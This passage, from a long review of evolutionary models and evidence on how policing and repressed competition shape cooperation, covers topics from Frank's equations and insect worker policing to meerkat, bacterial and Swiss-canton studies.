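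All six links hold for groups of clones, and none hold when members differ genetically and can compete. When competition is completely repressed, four hold. The other two fail because a population that falls short of what is best for the group may have no improvement that can spread, and a stable population may not have reached the best.

Equal prospects remove every reason to hold back an improvement, but they don't bring together the members needed to make it. Suppose a population lives in groups of four unrelated members who share all success equally, with an output of 1 each. A new behaviour would raise output to 2 each if at least two members of a group adopted it, but lower it to 0.9 each if only one did. A rare mutant with this behaviour is almost always the only one in its group. It gets 0.9, as do its companions, while the rest of the population gets 1, so the mutation dies out.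 In a group of clones, the mutant's three companions carry the mutation too, so all four get 2 and the mutation spreads at once.

Gardner and Grafen require only that members of a group have equal expected success, so their realized success can be very unequal. A colony can therefore include sterile workers, provided every member had the same chance of becoming one. They suggest that viewing a colony as a single agent is useful for honeybees, whose policing represses competition almost completely, but concede that no real species meets the condition perfectly. The single-agent view also can't explain how policing originated, because a group only counts as an agent once its internal conflicts are under control. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, note that the earlier theory also assumes members do not belong to different classes,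 which fits poorly with the insect colonies that first inspired the word "superorganism".

### Levelling in human groups

Many customs in human groups narrow the gaps between members' prospects without closing them completely. Examples include monogamy, which Alexander cited, and the sharing of food beyond the immediate family. The economist Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, calls such customs reproductive levelling and asks whether they could have let altruism evolve.

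In one model, an altruist gives up *h* of its own payoff to help a random member of its group. Levelling works like a tax, in which a proportion *t* of everyone's payoff goes into a pool that the members divide equally. An altruist therefore falls behind its neighbours by (1 − *t*)*h* instead of *h*. If *t* = ⅔, an altruist that gives up 0.06 falls only 0.02 behind.

Levelling makes altruism cheaper but gives it no advantage. In the model that comes from contests, which each group faces with probability *k* per generation. A group that loses disappears, and a survivor takes over its territory and doubles. Let *e* be how much likelier a group made up entirely of altruists is to survive a contest than a group with none, and let *F* be the fraction of the genetic variation that lies between groups. In large groups, altruism then spreads if

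F/(1 − F) > (1 − t)h/(2ke)

Bowles estimated these quantities from the genes and customs of recent foragers and from archaeology. He used 0.076 for F, the median of 13 estimates ranging from 0.007 to 0.170. He set t at ⅔ based on records of food sharing, and k at 1/7 based on evidence that warfare caused around 13 to 15% of deaths among foragers. He also assumed that five bands fought together, giving a group of about 32 breeding adults. The condition is slightly easier to meet in a group of this size than in a large one, because an altruist receives part of the benefit it provides.

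When e is ½, his figures imply that altruism can spread even if it reduces an individual's fitness by up to about 5% of baseline. Without levelling, the limit would be about 1.8%. Levelling therefore nearly triples the sacrifice that selection can support, even though it does not make prospects equal.

Bowles stresses that his estimates are rough. He could not measure e, so he tried ½ and 1, and using 1 nearly doubles both limits. Food sharing is also an imperfect proxy, because it evens out diets, while the model requires reproduction to be evened out. Nor should the formula be applied at the extreme of t = 1, where its right-hand side is zero and altruism would spread at any cost. This happens because the model assumes that territory limits a group's numbers and ignores any fertility the group might lose through altruism. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*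 reports that the anthropologist Robert Boyd thought it fair to use levelling to explain why human altruism is stable, but questioned whether it could explain how altruism began.

### People who choose without knowing their position

Experiments can test whether people reason as Harsanyi or Rawls expected. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. One group first considered a dilemma as if they had an equal chance of being any of the people affected, then answered it in its ordinary form. For instance, if one death would save five people, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of living if the one dies and a 1/6 chance otherwise.

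Huang and colleagues found that people made more utilitarian choices after this exercise. The effect appeared in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a choice about how self-driving cars should behave, and a choice between a more and a less effective charity for a real donation. They also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as people sticking to the first number they had considered.

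Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, got a result closer to Rawls's view. Their 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four, in which some positions were much more productive than others. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those already well placed. Some chose before learning their position and others after.

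In the first study (239 people), the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The ratios were 2.6 and 2.2 in two studies of about 890 people each, one of which used a game played in real time. When participants knew that their companions were computer programs, the ratio was 4.5. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so part of the effect may depend on seeing the word "disadvantaged".

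The two sets of results can be reconciled. When somebody dies under either option, the worst position is equally bad in both, so Rawls's rule gives no reason to prefer one, and saving more people is the obvious choice. In the harvesting game, people had to choose between a higher minimum and a higher total, and the veil made them more likely to choose the higher minimum.

The reason for the veil's effect is less certain. Participants' attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, whereas mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. This suggests fairness matters more than caution, but participants gave those explanations after choosing, and a question about risk may be a poor measure of how people behave. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Kameda and colleagues in which people's choices when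 dividing money among three others closely matched the lotteries they chose for themselves. So concern for the worst-off and dislike of risk may be hard to separate.

People have an equal chance of every position only until they learn which one is theirs. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues studied people who already knew an important fact about their position, their age. In two studies with 414 and 1,276 participants, they asked who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants generally opposed favouring the young, but reversed their view when asked what they would want if they didn't know their own age. However, they didn't have to give up anything to give this answer.

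To test this more directly, Weidinger and colleagues moved participants to new positions after the game and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. Some had chosen to help the disadvantaged and had benefited from that rule, but would get no help from it in their new position. In the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen the rule without knowing their position kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

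The gap partly reflects who was in each group. Someone who knew they were badly placed and chose to help the disadvantaged may have been helping themselves, which would explain why they changed their mind when their position improved. Even among those who chose behind the veil, a third abandoned the rule once it no longer benefited them. People who had chosen the largest total harvest, which is Harsanyi's answer, were much less likely to stick with it. When their new position was poor, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil stood by their choice, about the same as the 33% of those who had chosen without the veil.

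## Does policing make members cooperate, or only stop them competing?

A member of a group can take from its neighbours, damage the resource they all live on, or use its own time and energy to add to that resource. Ten herders who share a pasture can stop the taking by dividing the grass equally and stop the damage by limiting the number of animals. But if the pasture also needs a well, somebody still has to spend the time and energy to dig it.

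Policing in Frank's 1995 model limits what members can take from one another and the damage their competition does to the group. Group output is 1 − (1 − A)Z, where A is the average level of policing and Z is the average competitiveness. Output can never exceed 1, the amount a group produces when nobody competes, because members have no trait that would raise it further. The model therefore cannot show whether policed members would help the group. It does show that policing need not redirect members' effort to anything useful, since they respond by becoming more competitive.

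### When helping begins to pay

Suppose ten unrelated members divide their output equally, and one of them can give up 3 units of its own resources to add 10 units to that output. The group gains 7 units overall, but the helper gets back only 1, so it ends up 2 units worse off. Equal shares ensure that no other member gets more of the extra output than the helper does, but they don't make up for the 3 units it gave up. The economist Bengt Holmström identified the same problem in teams of workers who split what they produce together.

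Whether policing changes this depends on what the 3 consists of. If it is physical risk, such as the danger of falling down the well, policing leaves it at 3. But suppose the 3 is what the member would have gained by spending the same time and energy on its own reproduction. If policing destroys nine tenths of those offspring, reproducing yields only 0.3. The member then gives up only 0.3 by helping, which leaves it with a net gain of 0.7.

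In general, let B be what the help adds to the group's output, C what the member could earn by using its effort for itself, and *p* the fraction of C that policing blocks. Help pays when

rB > (1 − p)C

Without policing, this is Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for altruism between relatives. In the group of ten, r is 0.1, so members help only if policing blocks more than two thirds of the alternative. In a group of a hundred unrelated members, the helper gets back only 0.1, so policing has to block about 97%. If r is 0.5, the helper gets back 5 and helps without any policing.

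C must represent the best alternative still open to the member. Suppose the member could also rest, saving energy for a later chance to breed, and that this is worth 2. If policing blocks nine tenths of its present reproduction, the member will rest, because resting yields 2 and helping yields 1. Repression leads to active help only if it removes every option that yields more than helping.

Frank is cautious about this step in his 2003 article when he discusses symbionts, microbes that live inside a host. If the host lets chance decide which of them pass to its offspring, they gain nothing by fighting one another and should evolve to fight less. He adds that they would "perhaps" put the resources they save into traits that benefit the group. Random transmission removes the reward for fighting, but it doesn't make the symbionts use those resources to help the host.

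### Workers that stop laying eggs

Insect colonies show that repression can be intense without adding anything to what the group produces. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs. In Frank's 2003 model of this behaviour, a queen without competition has K sons. Each of her *n* workers tries to raise *z* sons, other workers destroy a fraction *a* of them, and each one that survives displaces α of the queen's sons. The colony's total is then

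K − αnz(1 − a) + nz(1 − a)

If each worker's son displaces exactly one of the queen's, α is 1, the last two terms cancel, and the colony has K sons at any level of policing. Policing then only shifts reproduction from the workers to the queen.

Workers can still gain from the shift. If a worker's relatedness to her own son is set at 1, her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/2. Her relatedness to another worker's sons is 1/4 + 1/(2m), where *m* is the number of males the queen mated with. This is 3/4 if the queen mated once and 0.3 if she mated with ten males. When the queen has more than two mates, a worker therefore gains by replacing a nephew with a brother. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers eat one another's eggs.

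In this model, workers still gain from laying eggs unless policing is complete. An extra egg gives a worker 1 − a sons, and she loses the same number of brothers, each worth half as much to her. Her gain shrinks as policing increases, but until then it stays positive because she gives up nothing else by laying. Frank noted other biologists' suggestion that workers with no chance to reproduce might put their effort into the colony instead. But he wrote that this reallocation "has not been shown empirically", and that nobody had worked out when it would happen.

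*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) assumes that a worker that lays eggs does no other work, so a colony's productivity falls in proportion to the number of laying workers. When workers refrain from laying because policing has made it no longer worthwhile, the paper calls this acquiescence.

Their figures for honeybees show what this requires. A colony has about 35,000 workers, and the queen lays as many male eggs as 25 laying workers would. A single layer who did no work would cost the colony 1/35,000 of its reproduction, whereas her eggs, if they all survived, would replace 1/25 of the queen's sons. On their scale, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to a brother, so each replacement is worth 0.25 to the layer. Colony reproduction is worth 0.25 to her for the brothers it includes and 0.3 for the sisters, or 0.55 in all. If a fraction S of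 her eggs survives policing, laying pays when

0.25 × S/25 > 0.55/35,000

Workers stop gaining by laying eggs when S falls below about 0.0016, which means policing has to destroy more than 99.8% of their eggs. So much policing is needed for the same reason that the group of a hundred needed more than the group of ten. One worker's labour makes almost no difference to so large a colony, so even a slim chance of a son is worth more to her than the work she gives up.

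Policing, as Wenseleers and colleagues estimate it, doesn't fully explain why so few honeybee workers lay eggs. They calculate that about 56% would lay if nobody policed, and they attribute the real figure of 0.01% to 0.1% to policing. Workers lay about 7% of male eggs but are the mothers of only 0.1% of adult males, which implies that policing removes about 99% of the male eggs workers lay. With that value in their equation, almost half of the workers should still lay. Either policing is more effective than the estimate, or something else also restrains workers, such as nestmates' aggression towards layers, which the model leaves out. The general pattern is better supported, since Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, found that fewer workers lay in species with more effective policing.

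The model also can't show that workers who stop laying start working, because that is one of its assumptions. Evidence has to come from comparing the behaviour of workers that lay and workers that don't. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) collects observations from many species in which laying workers do little or no work. In one ant species, workers' contests for dominance cut the time they spent on brood care by 15%. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced between 50% and 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. However, losing a queen may have other effects, so egg-laying may not account for the whole loss.

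Honeybees give a more controlled comparison, because some workers, known as rebels, have a higher reproductive potential than genetically similar normal workers. Kuszewska, Miler and Woyciechowski (2018), in *Honeybee rebel workers invest less in risky foraging than normal workers*, found that rebels began foraging later in life and tended more to collect nectar. They concluded that workers with better prospects of reproducing avoid dangerous work. In *Effects of Selection for Honey Bee Worker Reproduction on Foraging Traits*, bees selected for egg-laying by workers also foraged later, but they carried pollen loads of similar size. Reproductive prospects thus seem to affect when a worker takes up dangerous work more than how much she carries on each trip.

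Both studies compare bees that differ in their capacity to lay. Neither tested whether blocking a worker's reproduction makes her work harder, and she might do something else instead. According to *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites*, rebels move into foreign colonies more often than normal workers do. They may go there to lay eggs, in which case policing at home could shift some of a worker's effort to another colony.

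Indirect evidence comes from species in which the queen mates only once. Workers there are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness alone predicts that they won't police one another. Workers in several such ant and wasp species police anyway. This makes sense if egg-laying workers make the colony less efficient, and *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) attributes worker policing to colony efficiency rather than to relatedness alone. The ant *Camponotus floridanus* fits this explanation less well. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that its workers don't eat one another's eggs while the colony is young, when worker reproduction should harm the colony most. But workers in young colonies seem not to reproduce anyway, so there may be nothing to police.

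Blocked reproduction is most closely linked to helping when a larva develops into either a queen or a worker. In some stingless bees, a female larva raised on a worker's small ration can still become a dwarf queen. If her mother mated once, she is related by 0.5 to her own offspring and by 0.375 to a full sister's. A dwarf queen that would leave fewer than 75% as many offspring as a normal queen therefore does better to become a worker while a sister becomes queen. In *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, dwarf queens are less fertile than normal queens, and workers also kill most of them. They make up 86% of the queens a colony rears but only 22% of those that head colonies. Only 0.6% of the females in worker cells become dwarf queens. The rest develop into workers, with bodies suited to working for the colony.

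### Meerkats that could not breed

A field experiment on meerkats tested whether animals that can't reproduce help more. Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of up to 50. One dominant pair does most of the breeding, and the others guard and feed the pups. Subordinate females also try to breed, and the dominant female responds by attacking them, temporarily driving them out, or killing their pups.

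In *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* (2014), Bell, Cant and colleagues gave contraceptive injections to the subordinate females of six wild meerkat groups and salt water to those of six others, then swapped the treatments the next year. None of the females on the contraceptive was known to conceive, and they gave more food to the pups than those given salt water (P = 0.016), while the dominant females fed the pups as much as before. The dominant's pups were heavier when they first left the burrow and grew faster afterwards.

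Part of the extra feeding may have had another cause. Dominants attacked the treated females less and evicted fewer of them, which left more helpers per pup and spared those helpers the physical strain of exile. Bell and colleagues expected both causes to increase help, and the experiment can't separate their effects. In the untreated groups, however, females fed pups less while they were pregnant themselves, as a trade-off between breeding and helping would produce.

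Blocking reproduction also reduced one kind of help. Subordinate females sometimes nurse the dominant female's pups, and pups were heavier when more females did so, but fewer females nursed in the treated groups. Repression therefore increased bringing food to pups, which competes with a female's own breeding, but reduced nursing.

Dominant meerkats don't seem to force subordinates to work. Santema and Clutton-Brock (2012), in *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, played recordings of begging pups to simulate a greater need for food. The dominants were no more aggressive towards their helpers, and fed the pups more themselves. The dominant represses breeding, and any extra help comes from how subordinates use the effort they don't spend on it.

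### Bacteria that shared the cost of helping

Repression can reduce what a helper loses by blocking its alternatives or by spreading the loss over the group. In the group of ten, if all the members shared the loss of 3 equally, the helper would lose 0.3 and get back 1, a net gain of 0.7. It would gain the same amount if policing instead blocked nine tenths of its own reproduction.

Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues (2010), in *Repression of competition favours cooperation*, tested this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Its normal strain secretes the shared iron-capturing molecules that Griffin and colleagues studied. A mutant strain makes none and saves the resources, so the experimenters call it a cheat and the normal strain a cooperator. When iron is scarce, cheats alone grow 37% less than cooperators alone. But in a tube that starts with equal numbers of both, the cheats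 end up 1.57 times as common.

Each population consisted of 18 tubes: six with cooperators, six with cheats and six with an equal mixture. After a day's growth, the experimenters spread each tube's bacteria on a plate, where each colony's colour showed its strain. They then started each new tube with two colonies drawn at random from the plates, with productive plates more likely to be chosen. In the control treatment, each strain's chance of being picked from a mixed plate matched its frequency there, so cheats kept their advantage. In the other treatment, the two strains had equal chances. The experimenters repeated this 12 times in four populations per treatment.

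Cooperators rose from half of the population to 95.8% on average when competition was repressed. They took over completely in three of the four populations and reached 83% in the fourth. In the control treatment they ended at 36.1%. Relatedness was about 0.49 in both treatments, as expected with two founders per tube, so it can't explain the difference.

Their measured growth rates show why repression mattered. The table gives the expected success of one founding colony, with the output of a tube of pure cooperators set to 1.

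| Founding colony | With a cooperator | With a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, competition allowed | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Cheat, competition allowed | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Cooperator, competition repressed | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cheat, competition repressed | 0.38 | 0.31 |

When competition is allowed, a cooperator does slightly better than a cheat would if its partner cooperates, and slightly worse if its partner cheats. The two strains were therefore almost evenly matched, and chance strongly influenced the control populations. When competition is repressed, a cooperator does clearly better than a cheat would with either kind of partner.

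Kümmerli and colleagues also simulated the experiment with growth rates from two earlier studies, in which cheats gained more from cooperators. Cooperators fell to 0.8% and 0.2% in the control treatment, but again took over or nearly took over when competition was repressed.

The comparison rests on seven populations. The experimenters excluded one control population in which the cooperators changed, presumably by mutation, grew twice as well and outcompeted the cheats without any repression. Including it would have brought the control average to about 52%, much closer to the repressed treatment. They had reason to exclude it, since the mutant was no longer a fair match for the original cheat, but this population also shows that cooperators can escape exploitation by becoming harder to exploit.

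A more basic limit is that the design removed the disadvantage of cooperating. In a mixed tube, making the iron-capturing molecules causes a cooperator to grow less than the cheat, and giving both strains equal chances cancelled that loss. Theory then predicts that cooperation will spread whenever cooperators benefit their tube at all. Kümmerli and colleagues argue that the result was still not guaranteed, because the bacteria could evolve during the experiment. But the experiment tracked competition between two existing strains, one of which already cooperated, so it doesn't show that repression would lead a population without cooperators to evolve them. The bacteria also did no policing. The experimenters equalized the strains' chances with a random number generator, so neither strain spent any resources on enforcement.

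## When does policing arise and last, and when does it fail to?

In Frank's 1995 model, policing starts whenever relatedness is below 1 − c, then increases until it represses competition completely. Policing should therefore spread most easily in large groups of strangers. That prediction depends on several simplifying assumptions, and changing one of them reverses it.

### Policing in a ruined group

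In Frank's formula, the policing cost −ca is part of the member's share, which is multiplied by the group's output. A member that polices at level a therefore loses c × a × output, which is almost nothing where selfishness has ruined the group. El Mouden and colleagues relaxed the assumption that this cost scales with output.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how policing affects a member's offspring. If policing carries a 2% risk of dying before breeding, it reduces a member's expected offspring by 2%, so a member with poor prospects loses little. This fits Frank's formula. But if chasing off a rival uses up the food for one egg, the member loses one egg, whether it had enough food for ten eggs or only one.

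To make the cost fixed, we can take it out of the share:

w = [A + (1 − A)z/Z][1 − (1 − A)Z] − ca

Without policing, competitiveness still settles at 1 − r. A small increase in policing then raises output at the rate r(1 − r) and costs c, so policing starts only if

r(1 − r) > c

Here 1 − r is the share of output that competition has destroyed, and r is the fraction of any improvement that returns to the member responsible. Policing brings strangers little benefit because almost none of the recovered output returns to them, and it brings clones none because competition hasn't destroyed any of their output. The product r(1 − r) is largest at r = ½, where it is ¼. With c = 0.2, policing can start only when r is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and with c above ¼ it can't start at all. The formula therefore gives an intermediate range of relatedness, as El Mouden and colleagues found, though the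 exact limits depend on how c enters the model.

El Mouden and colleagues also examined how groups are connected, first in an "open" model, which treats relatedness as a free parameter, and then in a "closed" one, which derives it from the structure of the population. The closed model was an island model, in which the population lives in separate patches linked by migration. Young that stay at home compete for a limited number of places with their neighbours' young, who are often their relatives, so a group gains less by raising more of them. El Mouden and colleagues found that large groups and stronger competition among kin both work against policing.

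The table gives the highest cost at which policing can start in groups of unrelated members. The last column assumes that half of a member's rivals come from its own group, which replaces r in the fixed-cost condition with r(1 − s)/(1 − rs), where s = ½.

| Group size | Frank's cost | Fixed cost | Fixed cost, half of rivals from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
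| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Under Frank's assumption, larger groups can start policing at higher costs. With a fixed cost, they can start only if it is almost free.

### Lasting where it could not start

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing persists more readily than it invades. The fixed-cost formula shows how this can happen, because policed members become more competitive. For a given level of policing, competitiveness settles at

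z = (1 − r)/[1 − a(1 − r)]

and a little more policing brings a member a return of rz. In a group of ten unrelated members with c = 0.2, that return is 0.09 when nobody polices, so policing can't start. Under full policing, competitiveness reaches 9 and the return is 0.9, so nobody gains by policing less. The return equals the cost at a policing level of about 0.61. Below that level policing dies out, and above it policing increases until it is complete.

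The same kind of group can therefore stay at a fitness of 0.1 or at 0.8, depending on its history. Small mutations can't move it from the lower state to the higher one. A population might get there if its groups were once small families, with relatedness r near ½, and took in strangers only after policing was established. Policing might also spread at first for another reason, such as the meal a worker gets by eating another's egg.

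### Damage that policing can't undo

Full policing in Frank's model restores output to 1, as if nobody had competed. Real policing often comes too late to restore all of the lost output. By the time a worker eats another worker's egg, the colony has already spent food producing it and may recover only part of that food. El Mouden and colleagues found that full policing does not evolve when policing can't recover everything the group loses to selfishness.

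Suppose that policing at level A prevents only a fraction k of the damage it would prevent in Frank's model, so output is 1 − (1 − kA)Z. A competitive member then harms the group it depends on even under full policing, so competitiveness falls and policing falls with it, as they do when competitiveness has a cost of its own. With Frank's original cost, r = 0.4 and c = 0.2, policing settles at 0.94 and fitness at 0.74 if k is 0.9. If k is 0.5, policing settles at 0.5 and fitness at 0.49. Fitness would be 0.80 if policing could prevent all the damage and 0.40 if nobody policed.

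### When some members are stronger than others

Frank's 1996 model drops the assumption that all members have the same resources. Some individuals are more vigorous than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and each can adjust its policing to its own strength. Strong and weak members invest equally in competitiveness but very differently in policing. With c = 0.1, if half the members have 7.5% more resources than average and the other half 7.5% less, the stronger half polices at twice the group average and the weaker half doesn't police at all.

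A unit of policing takes a smaller proportion of a strong member's resources than of a weak member's. Strong members keep investing in policing until they have no more left than the weak do. Everyone then ends up with the same fitness, so a few members may do all the policing without losing out to those who do none. Frank reached this result numerically, and for large differences in strength he offered only a conjecture. He also hadn't fully worked out what relatedness means when behaviour depends on strength.

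### Police and civilians

A group may also divide into police and non-police because its members carry different genes. Frank's method assumes that nearly everyone in the population is alike and that mutations change behaviour only slightly. The models in *The evolution of competition and policing* instead allow alleles to be common or rare and to have effects of any size. In these models, police and "civilians" that don't police can coexist indefinitely under many conditions.

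Suppose full siblings have a fixed competitiveness of 0.8 and c is 0.4. Selection then favors more policing until the average level reaches two thirds. Above that level, output is so high that the loss from policing, which is a percentage of output, exceeds the gain. Now suppose the only available alleles produce full police or complete civilians, and carriers of one copy of each are in between. Neither allele can eliminate the other. The police allele spreads when it is rare because output is low. When almost everyone polices, the civilian allele spreads because its carriers avoid most of the loss while living in productive groups.

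Mixtures of strong and weak competitors can last in the same way. Selection in these models doesn't link competitive strength to policing, so a strong competitor is as likely to be police as civilian.

Such mixtures need not be permanent, because a new allele that brings behaviour closer to Frank's solution can invade them. In the long run, the genetic models agree with his. But the population reaches his solution only if mutations in both policing and competitiveness arise in a suitable order. More policing leads to more competitiveness, which favours still more policing, so an allele for strong policing may disappear if it arises before competitiveness has risen enough. Some sequences of mutations move the population further from Frank's solution.

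The article estimates that the process takes on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, and that few species last long enough to finish. With a mutation rate of one in a million per generation, that would be a trillion generations. The estimate seems too long for large populations, where many individuals can carry new mutations at once. Even so, if progress depends this much on luck, species with the same relatedness and costs may differ greatly in how much they police. Finding one that polices less than Frank's formula predicts would then be weak evidence against the theory.

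### Small changes in colony efficiency

In Frank's formula, policing always makes the group more productive, but it need not do so when insect workers police by killing one another's eggs. *Evolution of worker policing* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2016) therefore leaves open how policing affects a colony's efficiency, the rate at which it produces new queens and males. Policing might reduce efficiency because it takes up workers' time and energy, or because workers destroy some of the queen's eggs by mistake. It might raise efficiency if workers' eggs are less likely to survive than the queen's and compete with them for care, or if it discourages workers from laying. Olejarz and colleagues argue that these effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

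Their model tracks an allele that makes its carriers police, in colonies whose queen has mated with a given number of males. Relatedness alone favours policing only when the queen has more than two mates. When she has exactly two, relatedness is neutral, so efficiency decides the outcome. Policing can start in these colonies if efficiency is even slightly higher when half the workers police than when none do.

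Efficiency can also outweigh relatedness, either for or against policing. For a queen with one mate, Olejarz and colleagues plotted four cases. In each, 99% of the males are the queen's sons if half the workers police, and 100% if all do.

| Efficiency gain, half the workers police | Efficiency gain, all police | What happens to policing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 0.26% | Spreads when rare, but never to all workers |
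| 0.13% | 0.26% | Spreads to all workers and lasts |
| 0.12% | 0.24% | Can't spread when rare, and disappears if already common |
| 0.11% | 0.24% | Can't spread when rare, but lasts if already common |

Policing is less common in the first case than in the second, although it improves efficiency at least as much. A rare non-police allele ends up in some colonies where half the workers police. If those colonies do almost as well as fully policed ones, the allele persists.

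Policing can also fail to start where relatedness favours it, if it lowers efficiency. In one of the model's examples, where the queen has three mates, policing can't start because it lowers efficiency by 0.10% when a third of the workers police and by 0.21% when half do.

These thresholds are so small partly because of the numbers used in the example. In colonies of a once-mated queen where the new allele is still rare, either half or all of the workers police. If half of them already secure 99% of the males for the queen, the rest kill very few additional nephews, so relatedness gives little reason to oppose policing. If half the workers instead secured only 75%, and efficiency rose in proportion to the number of police, then under the same conditions full policing would have to raise efficiency by almost 7% before policing could start, compared with about 0.25% in the original example.

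Olejarz and colleagues also report that biologists have found worker policing in every species studied whose queens mate several times, but in only about 20% of those whose queens mate once. If efficiency alone mattered, the number of mates would be unlikely to predict policing this well. But Olejarz and colleagues object that researchers count the cases that fit the relatedness theory as support for it and attribute the exceptions to efficiency. This objection is reasonable because reliable measurements of efficiency are scarce, and an effect of a fraction of a percent would be very hard to detect.

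Some of the evidence for policing is also indirect. Researchers often infer it from genetic tests showing that most males are the queen's sons, but this would also be true if workers rarely tried to lay eggs. Comparisons of colonies within one species avoid many of the differences between species, but their results conflict. One study of nine saxon wasp colonies found more policing where the queen had mated with several males, but a later study of the same species found no such pattern.

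### Police spending in Swiss cantons

Rolf Kümmerli, who also led the bacterial experiment, tested the theory on people. *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* compares the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. As he applied it, the theory predicts that groups with higher relatedness show more self-restraint, that groups with lower relatedness invest more in policing, and that more policing leads to more cooperation.

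He measured the failure of self-restraint by registered crimes per resident, excluding drug and traffic offences, and policing by police spending per resident. In place of relatedness, he used an index of similarity that gave equal weight to the logarithm of a canton's population and its proportion of foreigners. Small cantons with few foreigners scored highest. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with fewer than 16,000 residents, had about 27 crimes per thousand people and spent 242 francs a head on police. Geneva had 141 crimes per thousand people and spent 794 francs a head.

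The first two predictions held in each of the three years he examined. After allowing for police spending, the correlation between similarity and crime was −0.56 in 2005, −0.71 in 2007 and −0.81 in 2009. The correlation between similarity and police spending ranged from −0.53 to −0.59. One exception was Uri, the canton with the smallest proportion of foreigners and only 35,000 residents, which spent 606 francs a head on police, nearly as much as Zürich's 630.

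The third prediction failed at first, because cantons that spent more on police had more crime, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. Kümmerli attributed this to governments spending more where there was already more crime, a problem economists had met before. He therefore compared changes in police spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 offences per thousand people. In the six that cut it, crime rose by 1.8 per thousand, but the uncertainty was 2.3, so those six alone don't establish a rise. The correlation between the changes in spending and crime was −0.44 (P = 0.04).

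Similarity is a poor substitute for relatedness, r. Group size contributes only 1/n to r, which is practically zero both in a canton of 16,000 people and in one of more than a million, so differences in population size are almost useless for estimating r. The proportion of foreigners doesn't measure r either. More populous cantons may have more crime for other reasons, such as visitors who commit or suffer crimes there but don't count as residents.

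Kümmerli suggests that people may still respond to similarity because it was once a sign of kinship. He also suggests that people in small, homogeneous communities may restrain themselves because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations. The second explanation is a form of reciprocity, which would fit the data just as well even if relatedness played no part. He warns that correlations can't establish causes, and proposes experiments that vary how similar participants are and measure how much they cooperate and police.

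The Swiss data can't separate Frank's prediction from El Mouden and colleagues' either. If r is practically zero in every canton, the cantons all fall where the two predictions differ most, since policing can evolve there under Frank's cost but not under a fixed cost. The cantons do have police, but this doesn't settle the matter, because governments set the police budgets and collect the taxes that pay for them.

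### What survives of Frank's result

If the cost of policing is fixed, Frank's condition r < 1 − c still determines whether policing lasts. Once policing is complete and competitiveness has settled, the return on a little more policing is 1 − r, which exceeds c exactly when r < 1 − c. The condition predicts when policing starts only if the cost of policing shrinks in proportion to what the members have left to lose.

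The effect behind his result also survives, because competition destroys more where relatedness is low, which leaves more for policing to save. Whether this is enough to start policing depends on how quickly the individual's return falls as relatedness declines, and on how much a member of a badly damaged group gives up by policing. The disagreement about large groups of strangers depends entirely on that last quantity, but few measurements bear on it.

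Honeybees, the best-known case of policing, don't settle the disagreement. Even when the queen has ten mates, relatedness among her workers is about 0.3, which is high enough for policing to start under either assumption if its cost is 0.2. Workers also gain by replacing nephews with brothers, which gives them a reason to police that Frank's model doesn't include. A decisive test would need a large group of nearly unrelated members in which policing arose from nothing, and a measurement of its cost to the first members that policed.

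## Is enforced cooperation less stable than voluntary cooperation?

A honeybee worker may lay no eggs for either of two reasons. She may be related closely enough to the colony's other young that she does better by working for them. Or other workers may destroy nearly every egg she could lay, so that she would gain less by laying than by working. Biologists call the first voluntary altruism and the second enforced altruism, though neither term implies that the bee decides anything. Voluntary altruism is the level of altruism that selection favours when nobody interferes, which corresponds to self-restraint in Frank's models. Enforced altruism is the level it favours once policing has stopped selfishness from benefiting the individual.

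Enforced and voluntary cooperation can look identical until something changes, such as a selfish stranger joining the group, enforcement lapsing, or some members finding a way around it.

### Insect workers with and without policing

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody policed. Suppose a colony has *e* workers that lay and *w* that work instead. A worker that switches to laying replaces about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, and the colony loses about 1/w of its productivity. She gains if

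(1/e)(r_son − r_male) > (1/w)(r_sister + r_male)

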